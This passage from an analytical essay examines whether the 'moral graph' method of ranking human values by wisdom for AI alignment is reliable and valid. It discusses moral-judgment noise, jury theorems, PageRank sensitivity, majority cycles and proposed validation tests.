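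When different people read each version, researchers can't tell how many individuals would change their answer. If 60% of one group approve of a policy in one version and 45% of a similar group approve in the other, at least 15% of people would answer the two versions differently. The true share could be much higher, because people who change in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, avoided this problem by testing the same people on different versions. They studied four types of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

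A person can give the same verdict under both wordings but be less confident in it under one. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that such shifts in confidence are a problem for moral philosophy even if people's verdicts are fairly stable. They matter less for the moral graph, in which a hesitant yes counts as much as a confident one. However, a change in wording that makes someone less confident may also turn a yes into a "not sure".

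Relying on experts may not avoid these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the wording and order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers as much as other people, even when the philosophers had specialised in the issues involved. People who have experience of both values in a story may have better reasons for their answer, but the way GPT-4 tells the story could still affect that answer.

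### Do general values last longer?

People might waver over a difficult case and still keep the same values for years. Rehren compared the dilemmas with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general statements, for example that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. The statements cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The table gives the range of correlations across the six dilemmas and across these five areas.

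| What people rated | Participants | Time between answers | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 288 | 6 to 8 days | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| General statements (students) | 123 | About 5 weeks | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| General statements (older sample) | 137 | 1 month | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| General statements (long-term study) | 127 | About 1 year | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| General statements (same long-term study) | 127 | About 2.5 years | 0.68 to 0.73 |

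People's ratings of general statements matched their earlier ratings about as closely after two and a half years as ratings of the dilemmas did after a week. If people's values changed quickly, the ratings should have changed far more over the longer interval. So much of the difference between two answers is probably noise that would appear within days, while the values behind the answers change slowly. The comparison is rough because the studies used different questions, scales and participants.

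People's answers to the general statements were still far from perfectly stable. Over the two and a half years, 13% to 20% of participants moved to the other side of the scale on a typical statement, depending on the area. Over the following year, 10% to 15% did. Rehren also notes that the long-term study apparently did not exclude inattentive participants, so careless answers may explain some of these changes.

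Tests of moral reasoning are more relevant to whether one way of thinking is better than another, but their reliability varies widely. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of 0.44 between repeated scores on the Moral Judgment Interview, which comes from Kohlberg's research tradition, and one of 0.72 for a shorter written test. The way researchers ask about moral thinking may therefore affect reliability as much as how stable that thinking is.

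### How reliability limits validity

The correlation between two rounds of answers also limits how closely the answers can match the truth. Suppose each answer has a part that is stable from week to week, plus noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the stable part. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the next, the correlation between the rounds estimates this share.

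Now suppose there were a perfect measure of whatever the answers are supposed to capture. Random noise cannot correlate with it, so only the stable part can. This gives

correlation with the perfect measure = correlation of the stable part with the perfect measure × √reliability

The first term on the right can't be greater than 1, so the result can't be greater than the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.81 for a reliability of 0.66. Even if the stable part of people's opinions were exactly right, their answers to the dilemmas would account for only 66% (0.81 squared) of the variation in the perfect measure.

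If participants remember their first answer and repeat it, the correlation between rounds will make their answers look less noisy than they were. Answers will look too noisy if participants change them because they learned something between rounds.

Counting contradictions gives a similar limit for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 100 people answer the same question twice and 14 of them contradict themselves. At most one answer in each contradictory pair can be right, so at least 14 of the 200 answers are wrong and at most 93% are right.

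But the other 86 people could all have been wrong both times, in which case only 7% of the answers would be right. Asking people twice can show that some answers must be wrong, but not that the stable ones are right. For example, someone asked every week in 1814 whether women should vote might have said no every time.

An error that recurs can make people's answers more consistent. In the moral graph trial, every participant who judged the move from discipline to curiosity read the same story, which had a happy ending. If the ending persuaded people once, it would probably persuade them again a month later. Their answers would then be consistent partly because of how GPT-4 wrote the story.

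Rehren thinks that even the measured level of instability is too high for moral philosophers to rely on judgments about particular cases. He compares these judgments to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are faulty. If you took one out at random, you would not be justified in trusting it without checking. Other philosophers have said they could accept being wrong about a fifth of the time. Rehren replies that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even wars.

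The kidney studies suggest that people can partly tell which of their judgments are unreliable. Participants were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs, and slower and less consistent on close ones. A developer could therefore be more confident that people would repeat their answers to easy questions, and treat answers to close ones as provisional. This consistency doesn't show that the answers to easy questions are correct.

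### Would wisdom judgments be as stable?

Participants in the moral graph trial judged three stories each in a single sitting, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have said the same a week later. The kidney studies are probably the best guide available because they also involve moral comparisons between two options, though choosing a patient is different from judging whether someone became wiser.

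Wisdom judgments may be less stable, partly because "wiser" can refer to careful thought, sensitivity to others or several other qualities, whereas every participant in the kidney studies knew what it meant to give someone a kidney. A father who has just regretted a hasty decision may take "wiser" to mean more careful when he judges a story, then take it to mean more sensitive a week later, after a talk with his son. The Dutch and Russian students who sorted statements from simplistic to wise also gave very noisy individual answers, although they sorted each set only once.

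Other differences could make wisdom judgments look more stable than they are. The kidney researchers shuffled the details of each pair so that participants would not recognise it. A story about someone who discovers astronomy is easier to remember, and a participant who recognises it may repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent. The story also favours one side, which could lead people to the same answer each time whatever they think of the two values.

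For a close pair such as discipline and curiosity, it seems reasonable to expect at least one participant in ten to change their answer within a week or two. If 14% did, as with the dilemmas, about two of the 15 people who judged an average edge would answer differently. When the vote was eight to seven, one changed answer could reverse the majority.

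## Does pooling many judgments remove the errors?

If enough people judge the astronomy story, the result depends little on whether one of them might have answered differently next month. But pooling doesn't remove bias that the judges share, and a wrong edge can also change the scores of values it doesn't connect.

### Averaging removes noise but keeps shared bias

Suppose participants had rated on a scale how much wiser each narrator became. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings, if one person's ratings have a reliability of r:

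kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, half of the variation in one person's ratings is noise. A person's lasting quirks count as noise here because other people don't share them. For 15 people, the formula gives 7.5/8, or about 0.94, so noise makes up about 6% of the variation in their average.

The other 94% is what the raters share, including any shared bias. Suppose half of it reflects real differences in wisdom, half reflects how appealingly GPT-4 wrote each story, and the two are unrelated. One person's ratings then have a correlation of 0.5 with real wisdom. Averaging 15 people's ratings raises the correlation to 0.68, and adding more people can't raise it above 0.71. A researcher who saw only the reliability of 0.94 would think the measurement was nearly perfect.

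### Condorcet's jury theorem

Participants in the trial gave verdicts rather than ratings, so a theorem about votes is more relevant. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses by majority between a correct answer and a wrong one. He assumed that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that errors are independent, meaning one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, larger groups are right more often, and very large ones are almost always right.

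The theorem doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a society could create the moral facts, as long as it did so before the vote.

Independence is harder to achieve. Participants in the trial did not see one another's answers, but people who never influence each other can still make the same mistake if something influences them all. The encyclopedia's examples of such influences include shared evidence, such as a witness report, and a hot room. In the trial, everyone who judged the move from discipline to curiosity read the same story.

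Suppose 70% of stories are fair, and each reader of a fair story has a 75% chance of judging correctly. The other 30% are misleading, and their readers have only a 25% chance. Averaged over all stories, a reader is right 60% of the time. The table compares majorities of such readers with majorities of independent voters.

| Voters | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
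| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 79% | 98% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 21% | 2% |
| All read the same story, each right 60% of the time on average | 69% | 70% |

When everyone reads the same story, 86 extra voters raise the majority's chance of being right by one percentage point, because the majority of a large group is right about as often as the story is fair. Giving each voter a different story about the same two values would help more. If each story independently had a 70% chance of being fair, the majority of 101 voters would be right 98% of the time. However, a slant common to all of GPT-4's stories, such as happy endings, would still mislead the majority.

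Klingefjord and colleagues want a graph to contain wiser values as more people take part. That may not happen if the newcomers are worse judges, even if people's errors are independent. If three people are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If 12 people who can only guess join them, the majority of all 15 is right 69% of the time. This could easily happen near the top of a ranking, where good judges may be rare.

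### How a wrong edge changes the ranking

If each edge is right 79% of the time and errors are independent, all three edges in a chain will be right about 49% of the time. If the 79% rate held for all 100 edges in the trial, about 21 would point the wrong way. If errors were shared, for example because GPT-4 favoured the same kind of value in every story, chains would more often be entirely right or entirely wrong.

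The three values from the trial show how one wrong edge affects PageRank scores. Participants judged mentors and exploration (A) wiser than a list of viewpoints (B), and critical thinking (D) wiser than A. D came first with a score of about 0.47, ahead of A with 0.34. If the second judgment was wrong and the edge should run from D to A, correcting it lowers D's score to 0.21 and raises A's to 0.57. D then ties with B for last place, although nobody has compared the two.

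Removing an edge can also have a large effect. Without the edge between A and D, D's score falls to 0.26 and A takes first place. If five of nine participants had favoured D, one changed answer would be enough to remove that edge.

*Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability*, by Ng et al., gives conditions under which PageRank stays stable when a few links change, and examples of instability where those conditions fail. *Ranking stability and super-stable nodes in complex networks* reports that PageRank is unreliable on random networks with missing or noisy links, but that on networks where a few points have very many links, some points keep their rank through almost any disturbance. The trial's graph had 100 arrows for 85 values, so most values had two arrows or fewer pointing at them, and their ranks could easily depend on a single arrow.

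*GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments by how they attack and defend one another, and it also warns that the ranking may inherit errors if biased or noisy scorers assess the individual links. PageRank likewise takes the arrows as given, so it gives a high score to a value at the end of a chain whether people's insight, a persuasive story or chance put it there.

### Another explanation for the "expert" value

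The "expert" value in the abortion scenario, Informed Autonomy, rose when values were ranked by PageRank but not when they were ranked by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues attribute the rise to the expertise of the participants behind the value, but the way PageRank counts arrows could also explain it.

Suppose instead that GPT-4 wrote six stories ending in Informed Autonomy and only one ending in some other value, and that participants judged them by tossing coins. On average, half of the stories would win a majority, so three arrows would lead to Informed Autonomy and half an arrow to the other value. Informed Autonomy would tend to rise in the ranking as more arrows were added, even though nobody had recognised any wisdom in it. It would have no such advantage in a direct vote, which doesn't count arrows.

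The gap between the two rankings therefore fits both explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing how many stories ended in Informed Autonomy and how often participants rejected those stories.

### Does wisdom carry along a chain?

PageRank passes support from B through A to D, which makes sense only if D is also wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a wiser value seems to imply that D is wiser than B. If someone who has A no longer needs B, and someone who has D no longer needs A, then someone who has D should need neither.

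This is less certain when we look at the actual values. Finding a mentor may be wiser than reading a list of viewpoints, and thinking critically about viewpoints may be wiser than relying on a mentor. But a girl who wants to think critically about different views on abortion has to know what they are, so she may need the list again. Each step can be an improvement and still lose something that only the first value provided.

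Klingefjord and colleagues write that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, but that more research is needed. Their evidence is the survey about fair positions, which doesn't test transitivity. Each participant saw a chain of three values, so the researchers could have asked whether the top one was wiser than the bottom one.

The Meaning Alignment Institute recognises a related danger in its plan to let a superintelligent AI extend the graph. It writes that a series of sound steps, each of which people can check, must not lead to a "biased or bizarre moral graph". Even if people judged 95% of the steps correctly, a chain of ten would be free of error only about 60% of the time.

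### Cycles

A majority can contradict itself even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three parents rank the values in the homework scenario from most to least wise:

- The first parent ranks curiosity, discipline, family environment.
- The second ranks discipline, family environment, curiosity.
- The third ranks family environment, curiosity, discipline.

Two of the three people think curiosity is wiser than discipline, two think discipline is wiser than family environment, and two think family environment is wiser than curiosity. The arrows form a cycle, so no value ranks highest.

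Condorcet discovered this problem too. In the twentieth century the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Klingefjord and colleagues hope to avoid such results by going beyond preferences and collecting people's views on how values fit together. This information may help, since two parents who learn that their values suit different contexts no longer need to vote between them. But where the context is the same, the researchers still settle each pair of values by majority, the step that produces cycles.

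The trial's graph had only one small cycle, but random answers would probably have produced only a few as well. It takes 84 edges to connect 85 values, and arrows along those edges cannot form a cycle whichever way they point, because no route leads back to the start. If the graph was a single connected network, only 16 of its edges were left to close a loop. Random arrows turn a loop of three values into a cycle one time in four, and a loop of four values one time in eight. According to its 2023 report, the institute also leaves out edges that would create loops, so a graph built by that rule would have no cycles however inconsistent people were.

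### Who chooses the pairs?

The 100 edges cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs, so the language model's choice of pairs affects the ranking even if every participant judges perfectly. Suppose two values are equally wise, but the model writes six stories that lead to the first and one that leads to the second. If participants accept all seven, and the starting values have no other edges, PageRank gives the first value more than three times the score of the second.

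Timing could have a similar effect. The software wrote stories continuously while people took part, so a card that entered the pool early had more time to receive arrows than one a participant wrote on the last day.

Methods like PageRank can do well with more complete data. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) modified PageRank for elections in which voters rank the candidates, and tested it on nearly 2,000 real elections and more than 20,000 internet polls. At the usual damping settings, it always found the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every other one head to head. But ranked ballots give a result for every pair of candidates, while the moral graph has none for 97% of its pairs.

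Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting people's judgments moves moral decisions elsewhere, often out of sight, rather than removing the need for them. One example is the choice of which values to compare. A participant can reject a story but has no way to object that the model never compared a particular pair of values.

### What a comparison of two values leaves out

Some opinions can't be expressed as a comparison between two options, so collecting more comparisons will not recover them. Flanigan and Si analyse this mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for a single person with several priorities about how an automated system should decide. Their main example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups. Someone may want the system to save as many people as possible, to spare their own family, and to avoid harming any protected group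 disproportionately.

The last of these depends on all of the system's decisions together. Whether it should spare a particular group today depends on whom it spares in other cases, which a question about one case leaves out. Flanigan and Si prove that answers to such questions can contain no evidence of some priorities of this kind, even if the researcher suspects that they exist.

Similarly, a parent might want ChatGPT to encourage discipline in some families and curiosity in others, so that one company doesn't push millions of children in the same direction. She may still agree that the narrator of the astronomy story became wiser, but that answer supports giving every parent the same advice, which she wanted to avoid.

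Forcing people to choose causes another problem, because someone who is undecided may answer arbitrarily or by some rule of thumb. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, from conflict, as when it will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers. In simulations, forced answers in such cases sometimes made their model of the person much less accurate. When simulated people could report that they were undecided, the model needed considerably fewer questions.

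The moral graph trial improved on a forced choice by letting participants answer "not sure". But that answer doesn't distinguish a father who sees no difference in wisdom between two values from one who is torn between them. The second father might welcome a third value that balances the two, which is what the graph's designers are looking for.

### When the majority decides an edge

Suppose 30% of people think a certain religious value is wiser than a secular one, and the other 70% think the reverse. If 15 people chosen at random judge the pair, the minority view wins only 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, the arrow points to the secular value. Unless the developer gives arrows different weights, that arrow looks the same as one that everyone supported.

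The stricter rule in the institute's 2023 report would often leave this edge out, because a substantial minority disagrees with its direction. The minority can therefore block a ranking without being able to add its own to the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues describe such gaps as pluralistic and say they leave the matter to the model's discretion. The model's earlier training, in which the participants had no say, would then determine how it treats the two values.

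The design offers minorities some protection. Each edge applies only in a stated context, so a religious value could win for devout users and lose elsewhere. The software also showed people stories close to their own values, which could make religious participants a majority among those who judged religious cards. These protections work only if the language model describes the contexts narrowly enough and proposes the right pairs of values.

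### How other rules cope with the same errors

Suppose that 70 of 100 parents live by value B, 20 by A and ten by D. Each parent approves of their own value and of any value next to it in the chain from B through A to D. If they vote for the value they live by, B wins with 70 votes. A bridging rule selects A because it is the only value that all three groups approve of. In a moral graph, the parents who live by B may recognise that A is wiser, and those who live by A may recognise that D is wiser. D then wins, although only ten parents live by it.

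If D is the wisest value, the graph correctly selects it and the other two rules do not. But the graph's result depends on the step from A to D, which perhaps 15 people judged. If a persuasive story misled them, D wins by mistake, while the vote and the bridging rule are unaffected because neither uses the story. The graph therefore does better when people can reliably recognise the next step up and their errors are independent.

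A direct vote does better when there are few options and the errors are mostly noise. If all 500 participants compared the same two values and each had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would almost certainly be right. Spreading 1,500 judgments over 100 edges lowers the chance of a correct majority to 79% at best. A vote on all 85 values would also be less precise than a vote on two. In the trial's separate step where each participant saw six cards, a card appeared about 35 times on average. But a mistake about one card there changes only that card's vote count.

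Bridging does better against political bias. Suppose a story flatters liberals, so that 80% of them call the change wise and only 35% of conservatives do. In a group with equal numbers of each, 57.5% say yes, so a simple majority rule would probably record the new value as wiser. A bridging rule that required a majority of both liberals and conservatives would probably reject it.

When few people judge each edge, the bridging rule also rejects many correct edges. Suppose seven people from each party judge a story, and everyone has an independent 60% chance of being right. A correct edge then wins a majority in both parties only about 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority of 15 people. A wrong edge is accepted about 8% of the time instead of 21%. The bridging rule is therefore the better choice only if the developer cares more about avoiding wrong edges than about keeping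 correct ones.

None of the three rules corrects a bias that both parties share. If a story's happy ending persuades 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats that a worse value is wiser, larger samples make both majority rules more likely to accept the mistake. A direct vote without stories avoids that error but still reflects the prejudices that most voters already hold.

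## What tests would validate a ranking by wisdom?

Nobody can check a moral graph against a known answer, the way you can check that a thermometer reads zero in melting ice, because there is no agreed list of values ranked by wisdom. If there were, developers could train a model on that list and would not need the graph.

### Validation without an agreed standard

Psychologists have the same difficulty with qualities such as anxiety. The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outside measure that everyone accepts. An employer can check whether a puzzle test identifies good workers by comparing workers' scores with their later output. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains what to do when no criterion is good enough. The researcher asks what else the test might be measuring, then looks for predictions that would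 fail if it measured that instead.

In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it may also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would dread failing too. Further studies can separate the two. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after a painful electric shock, the test probably has something to do with anxiety. If the scores are unrelated to career aims and social class, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

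In the moral graph trial, people may have said yes because they saw a gain in wisdom, because they liked the new value, because their own side holds it, or because GPT-4's story was well told. In a useful test, these explanations would predict different results.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe how a measure can become better than the standard it started from. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. They later trusted thermometers more than their hands because the readings were more regular and a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. A moral graph could likewise start by agreeing with judgments nobody doubts, such as that patience with a child is wiser than cruelty. But no comparable theory supports it. Taylor and Chang describe what a gain in wisdom would be, but they don't explain why answering yes to a story written by GPT-4 should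 indicate one.

The table sets out eight tests of an edge from value A to value B, or of the ranking as a whole.

| Test | Comparison | Supports the ranking | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judgments | The same person's answers weeks apart | Most people repeat their answer, and those who change can say what they learned | Many people switch back and forth without a reason |
| Reverse the story | Share of yeses for A to B and for B to A | A clear majority in one direction only | Similar shares in both directions |
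| Ask three questions | Which value is wiser, which people prefer, which their own side holds | Answers about wisdom often differ from the others | Answers about wisdom match preference or party |
| Ask experienced judges | People who went from A to B and people who went from B to A | Both groups call B wiser | Each group favours the value it holds now |
| Follow people for years | Rates of moving from A to B and back | More people move to B, for reasons that hold up | Equal rates, or moves that follow fashion |
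| Judge past changes | Changes now thought progress and changes now thought mistaken | The method approves of progress far more often | It approves of both about equally |
| Go to other cultures | Direction of the same edge in each place | The same direction, or differences that a narrower context explains | Directions that follow local custom |
| Train models | A model trained on the ranking, one on a simple vote, one on shuffled edges | The people affected later rate the first model highest | The model with shuffled edges does as well |

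A failed prediction doesn't show whether the ranking or the test is wrong. If experienced parents disagree with an edge, for example, the edge may be wrong or the parents may be poor judges. A single failure should therefore count less against the ranking than failures in several different tests.

### Repeating the judgments

The moral graph trial collected all its judgments in one sitting, so the simplest addition would be to ask the same people again a few weeks later. Researchers could also repeat some stories within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did with the kidney choices, to separate noise from real change. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as they do after a few weeks, most of the changes are probably noise.

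Since participants may recognise the astronomy story, half of them could reread it while the other half read a new story about the same two values. If answers change more often with the new story, the difference measures how much the storytelling affects people's judgments. If around 14% of answers change, about 510 repeated judgments would be enough to measure that rate to within three percentage points. This would require 170 people judging three stories each, or somewhat more people, because one person's answers are not fully independent.

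An experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows why consistent answers are not enough. The researchers trained a small Google model to argue well about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs and learned to write more like the winners. On a separate set of difficult dilemmas, swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after.

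The model's judgment did not improve, however. When the researchers presented everyday conflicts from both people's points of view, it sided with whoever was telling the story 44% of the time, compared with 45% before training. Its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. People may respond to training differently than a language model does, but a participant could also give very stable answers because she always believes the narrator.

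### Reversing the story

Researchers could test whether participants are just taking the narrator's word by showing half of them the astronomy story and the other half an equally long and cheerful reverse story. Each participant would read only one, because someone who had just said yes to one story might reject the other only to seem consistent. Using several stories in each direction would keep one unusually good story from deciding the result.

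If 75% of each half say that the narrator became wiser, the answers don't show which value people consider wiser, because a yes is equally likely whichever value the story ends with. The trial's majority rule would still draw an edge, pointing whichever way GPT-4 had happened to write the story. If 75% say yes to the astronomy story and only 25% to its reverse, a yes is three times as likely in one direction as in the other.

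People may have good reason to say yes in both directions. A strict parent may gain something by learning about curiosity, and an easy-going parent by learning about discipline. But by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person who has the wiser value no longer needs the other one. This could be true in both directions only if the two values served the same purpose equally well, and then neither should rank above the other.

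Comparing the two versions also removes most of the effect of people's tendency to say yes. Let t₁ be the share of people who really think that moving to curiosity is a gain, t₂ the share who think so of moving to discipline, and a the share of everyone else who say yes anyway. Then

difference between the shares of yeses = (1 − a)(t₁ − t₂)

If a is the same for both stories, the value that more people really think wiser always comes out ahead, unless everybody says yes to everything. With the earlier figures of 45%, 55% and one in ten, discipline correctly comes out ahead by nine points.

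The number of people needed for each version is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of yeses for the two versions, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, and 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

| True shares of yeses | People needed per version |
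|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | About 15 |
| 60% and 40% | About 97 |
| 55% and 45% | About 390 |

The trial collected about 15 to 21 judgments per edge, depending on the edge count used. A test with fifteen people per version could confirm a very lopsided split, but it would detect a true 60/40 split less than one time in five.

Testing all 100 edges at 97 people per version would take 19,400 judgments, about 13 times as many as the trial collected. A smaller test would repeat the trial at its original size with half the stories reversed. With 750 judgments in each direction, researchers could detect an average difference of about seven points, or a little more after allowing for people who judge several stories. They would learn whether direction matters in general, but not which edges to trust.

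A mixed result seems likely, such as 70% in one direction and 55% in the other. A developer could then keep the edges with large gaps and drop the rest.

### Wisdom, preference and party

Reversing the story tests whether the way GPT-4 wrote it affects people's judgments, but people may also favour one direction because they like the value at the end. To check this, researchers could randomly divide participants into three groups and show every group the same pairs of values. One group would say which value is wiser, another which they would rather live by, and the third which most people on their own political or religious side would choose.

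A ranking by wisdom can be valid even if it partly matches a ranking by preference. People who think a value is wiser will often prefer it, but if the two judgments always matched, asking about wisdom would add nothing to an ordinary vote. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which churchgoers scored higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, as they should. If the match had been perfect, the scale would only have recorded who went to church.

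Noise makes the answers look more different than they are, so researchers need to correct for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of wisdom answers × reliability of preference answers)

For each pair of values, researchers would take the share of people who call one value wiser and the share who prefer that value, then correlate these shares across all pairs. If both sets of shares have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.78 to 0.98, so the two questions would measure almost the same thing. The same correction raises a correlation of 0.50 to only 0.63, so people could be making a separate judgment about wisdom.

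The pairs on which the groups disagree would be the most interesting. If most parents prefer discipline but call curiosity wiser, their preference can't explain their answer. They may still have absorbed the idea that enlightened parents value curiosity. The third question would reveal this only if people associate the idea with their own side.

### People who have lived by both values

Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants can assess moral reasoning without having lived through it. Researchers could test this by asking people who have lived through it, as Mill's argument for experienced judges recommends. They would need both parents who moved from discipline to curiosity and parents who moved the other way, since each group has a motive to defend its latest choice.

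Imagine 100 parents of each kind. If 80 of the first group call curiosity wiser and 80 of the second call discipline wiser, the answers mainly show that people approve of how they live now. But if 60 of the parents who went back to discipline still call curiosity wiser, they are judging against their own choice, which they may have made because they were tired or short of time. Their answers would be much better evidence for curiosity. If people without the experience gave similar answers, that would support using them as judges.

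These parents' memories may be wrong, as research on reported growth suggests. A more careful study would record people's values now and track how those values change over years. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the moral graph as a map of moral learning, so people's values should change in the direction of its arrows more often than against it.

Researchers would have to compare the share of people who leave each value, because the number who switch also depends on how many held each value to begin with. If 800 parents live by discipline and 200 by curiosity, and a tenth of each group switches to the other value in a year, 80 parents move to curiosity and only 20 move to discipline. Four times as many parents then seem to find curiosity wiser, even though both groups switch at the same rate. Noise also produces false switches, so researchers should count a switch only if the person still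 holds the new value at the next interview.

Even if people move from one value to another more often than the reverse, that would not prove the second value is wiser, since people also drift towards whatever is fashionable or easy. Interviewers should therefore ask for reasons soon after each change and check them where they can. If most moves to curiosity follow a popular book about parenting, the graph may reflect fashion rather than wisdom.

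A long study like this would help developers decide whether an AI should follow people's earlier judgments or their later ones, but it would be hard to complete. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 people passed the attention checks, but only 132 finished all five sessions over about two weeks. Keeping parents in a study for five years would require much more effort and money.

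### Would the method have endorsed eugenics?

All the tests so far could miss an error that nearly everybody makes. In the early twentieth century, for example, many educated people in the United States and Europe came to support eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. Many thought themselves more scientific and more humane than their parents. A moral graph built in 1920 might well have included an arrow towards eugenics.

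A historical test would apply the method to changes that people now regard as progress, such as the rejection of slavery, and to changes they now regard as mistakes. Suppose the method approves of 18 out of 20 changes in the progress group. If it also approves of 16 out of 20 mistakes, it is only about 1.1 times as likely to approve of progress as of a mistake, so its approval is very weak evidence that a change is progress. If it approves of only four mistakes, it is 4.5 times as likely to approve of progress.

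Today's participants know how eugenics turned out, so researchers would have to disguise the idea. They could write a card called "Care for Future Generations", with items such as "suffering that a community could have prevented" and "chances to give every child a healthy start". In the story, someone who used to give money to the sick visits an overcrowded hospital and comes to care about preventing illness before birth. If most readers call this person wiser, the method would have accepted the change.

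A developer who trains a model on a card like this needs to know whether it excludes terrible applications, and this card does not exclude the eugenicists' application. The developer needs to know this even if the card describes a good value that eugenicists misapplied, as defenders of the moral graph could plausibly argue.

The test is also circular, because researchers use today's standards to decide which past changes were mistakes. If those standards are wrong about something, the test will favour methods that are wrong about the same thing. It can still expose a method that would have counted almost anything people admired at the time as an improvement.

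Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, an early tool for this kind of work. They collected texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, trained two language models for each century (18 in all), and measured the models' values on 19 scales. They also set three tasks. An AI has to keep up with values as they change from century to century in the first task and predict later values in the second. In the third, it also influences the simulated humans it learns from.

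These tasks can't replace a test with eugenics, because their scoring treats later values as better, even though Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress. An AI scores well on prediction if its values come close to those of later centuries, so a method that adopted a harmful idea early could gain points if the idea then spread for a century.

The best prediction score, 31.7, came from a method that simply updated the AI to each century's values. The best method that projected trends into the future scored 31.3. The researchers call the results exploratory and say their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the models started from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern writing.

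Newer models avoid that last problem because their developers train them only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest is Talkie, which was trained on English texts published before 1930 and so has no information about how eugenics ended. Researchers could give it stories that lead towards eugenics and stories that lead away from it, many times each, and compare how often its answers describe the narrator as having become wiser.

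In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict how an AI would complete sentences on disputed subjects, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Half the participants predicted Talkie's completions and half predicted a modern model's. Before and after the task, they rated from one to seven how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the other. People's beliefs about the past therefore seem easy to change, so a historical test should show its judges the arguments people made at the time.

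The study did not test wisdom judgments, but its standards for experiments with models trained on historical texts would help anyone testing them. Researchers should say which texts the model learned from, check that no later knowledge has leaked in, record how they chose its answers, and compare it with a suitable modern model. They should also compare its opinions with evidence from the period, such as opinion polls.

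A model trained on old books is a poor substitute for the people of the time. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model does not establish what people believed. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them, and that the written record is a biased sample. Answers from Talkie that favored eugenics would be a warning about the method, but answers that opposed it might only reflect which books survived.

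### Other cultures

Researchers can also look for shared bias by asking people with different upbringings. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how well their method works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a larger graph with participants from around the world and 100 cases instead of three.

A good test would have local people write the cards and stories, since translated American stories would carry American assumptions. The researchers should also predict which edges will hold everywhere. If parents in Lagos and Chicago both call curiosity wiser when a child lacks motivation, the judgment is less likely to reflect an American fashion. If they disagree, the difference may disappear when both groups consider a narrower context, such as a child facing an exam at age 11 that decides which school they can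 attend.

Agreement would not be conclusive, because most societies accepted slavery at some time. And if the same language model wrote all the stories, people everywhere might be responding to its style.

### Comparing trained models

Even if an edge passes all these tests, a developer still needs to know whether training on the ranking makes an AI better. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to ask whether people prefer a model trained on the graph. That test would not show whether the ranking itself helps, because users might like the model for the detailed cards rather than for their order.

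Comparing three models trained on the same cards would separate these explanations. One would use the moral graph, one a simple vote on the cards, and one a graph with the same edges pointing in random directions. If people like the model with random edge directions as much as the one with the real graph, the wisdom judgments have contributed nothing.

Researchers should assign users to the models at random without telling them which one they have. They should also wait before asking for ratings, because a pleasant answer can turn out to be bad advice. Three months later, they could ask a parent to rate the advice about homework, and separately ask the child whether things at home had improved.

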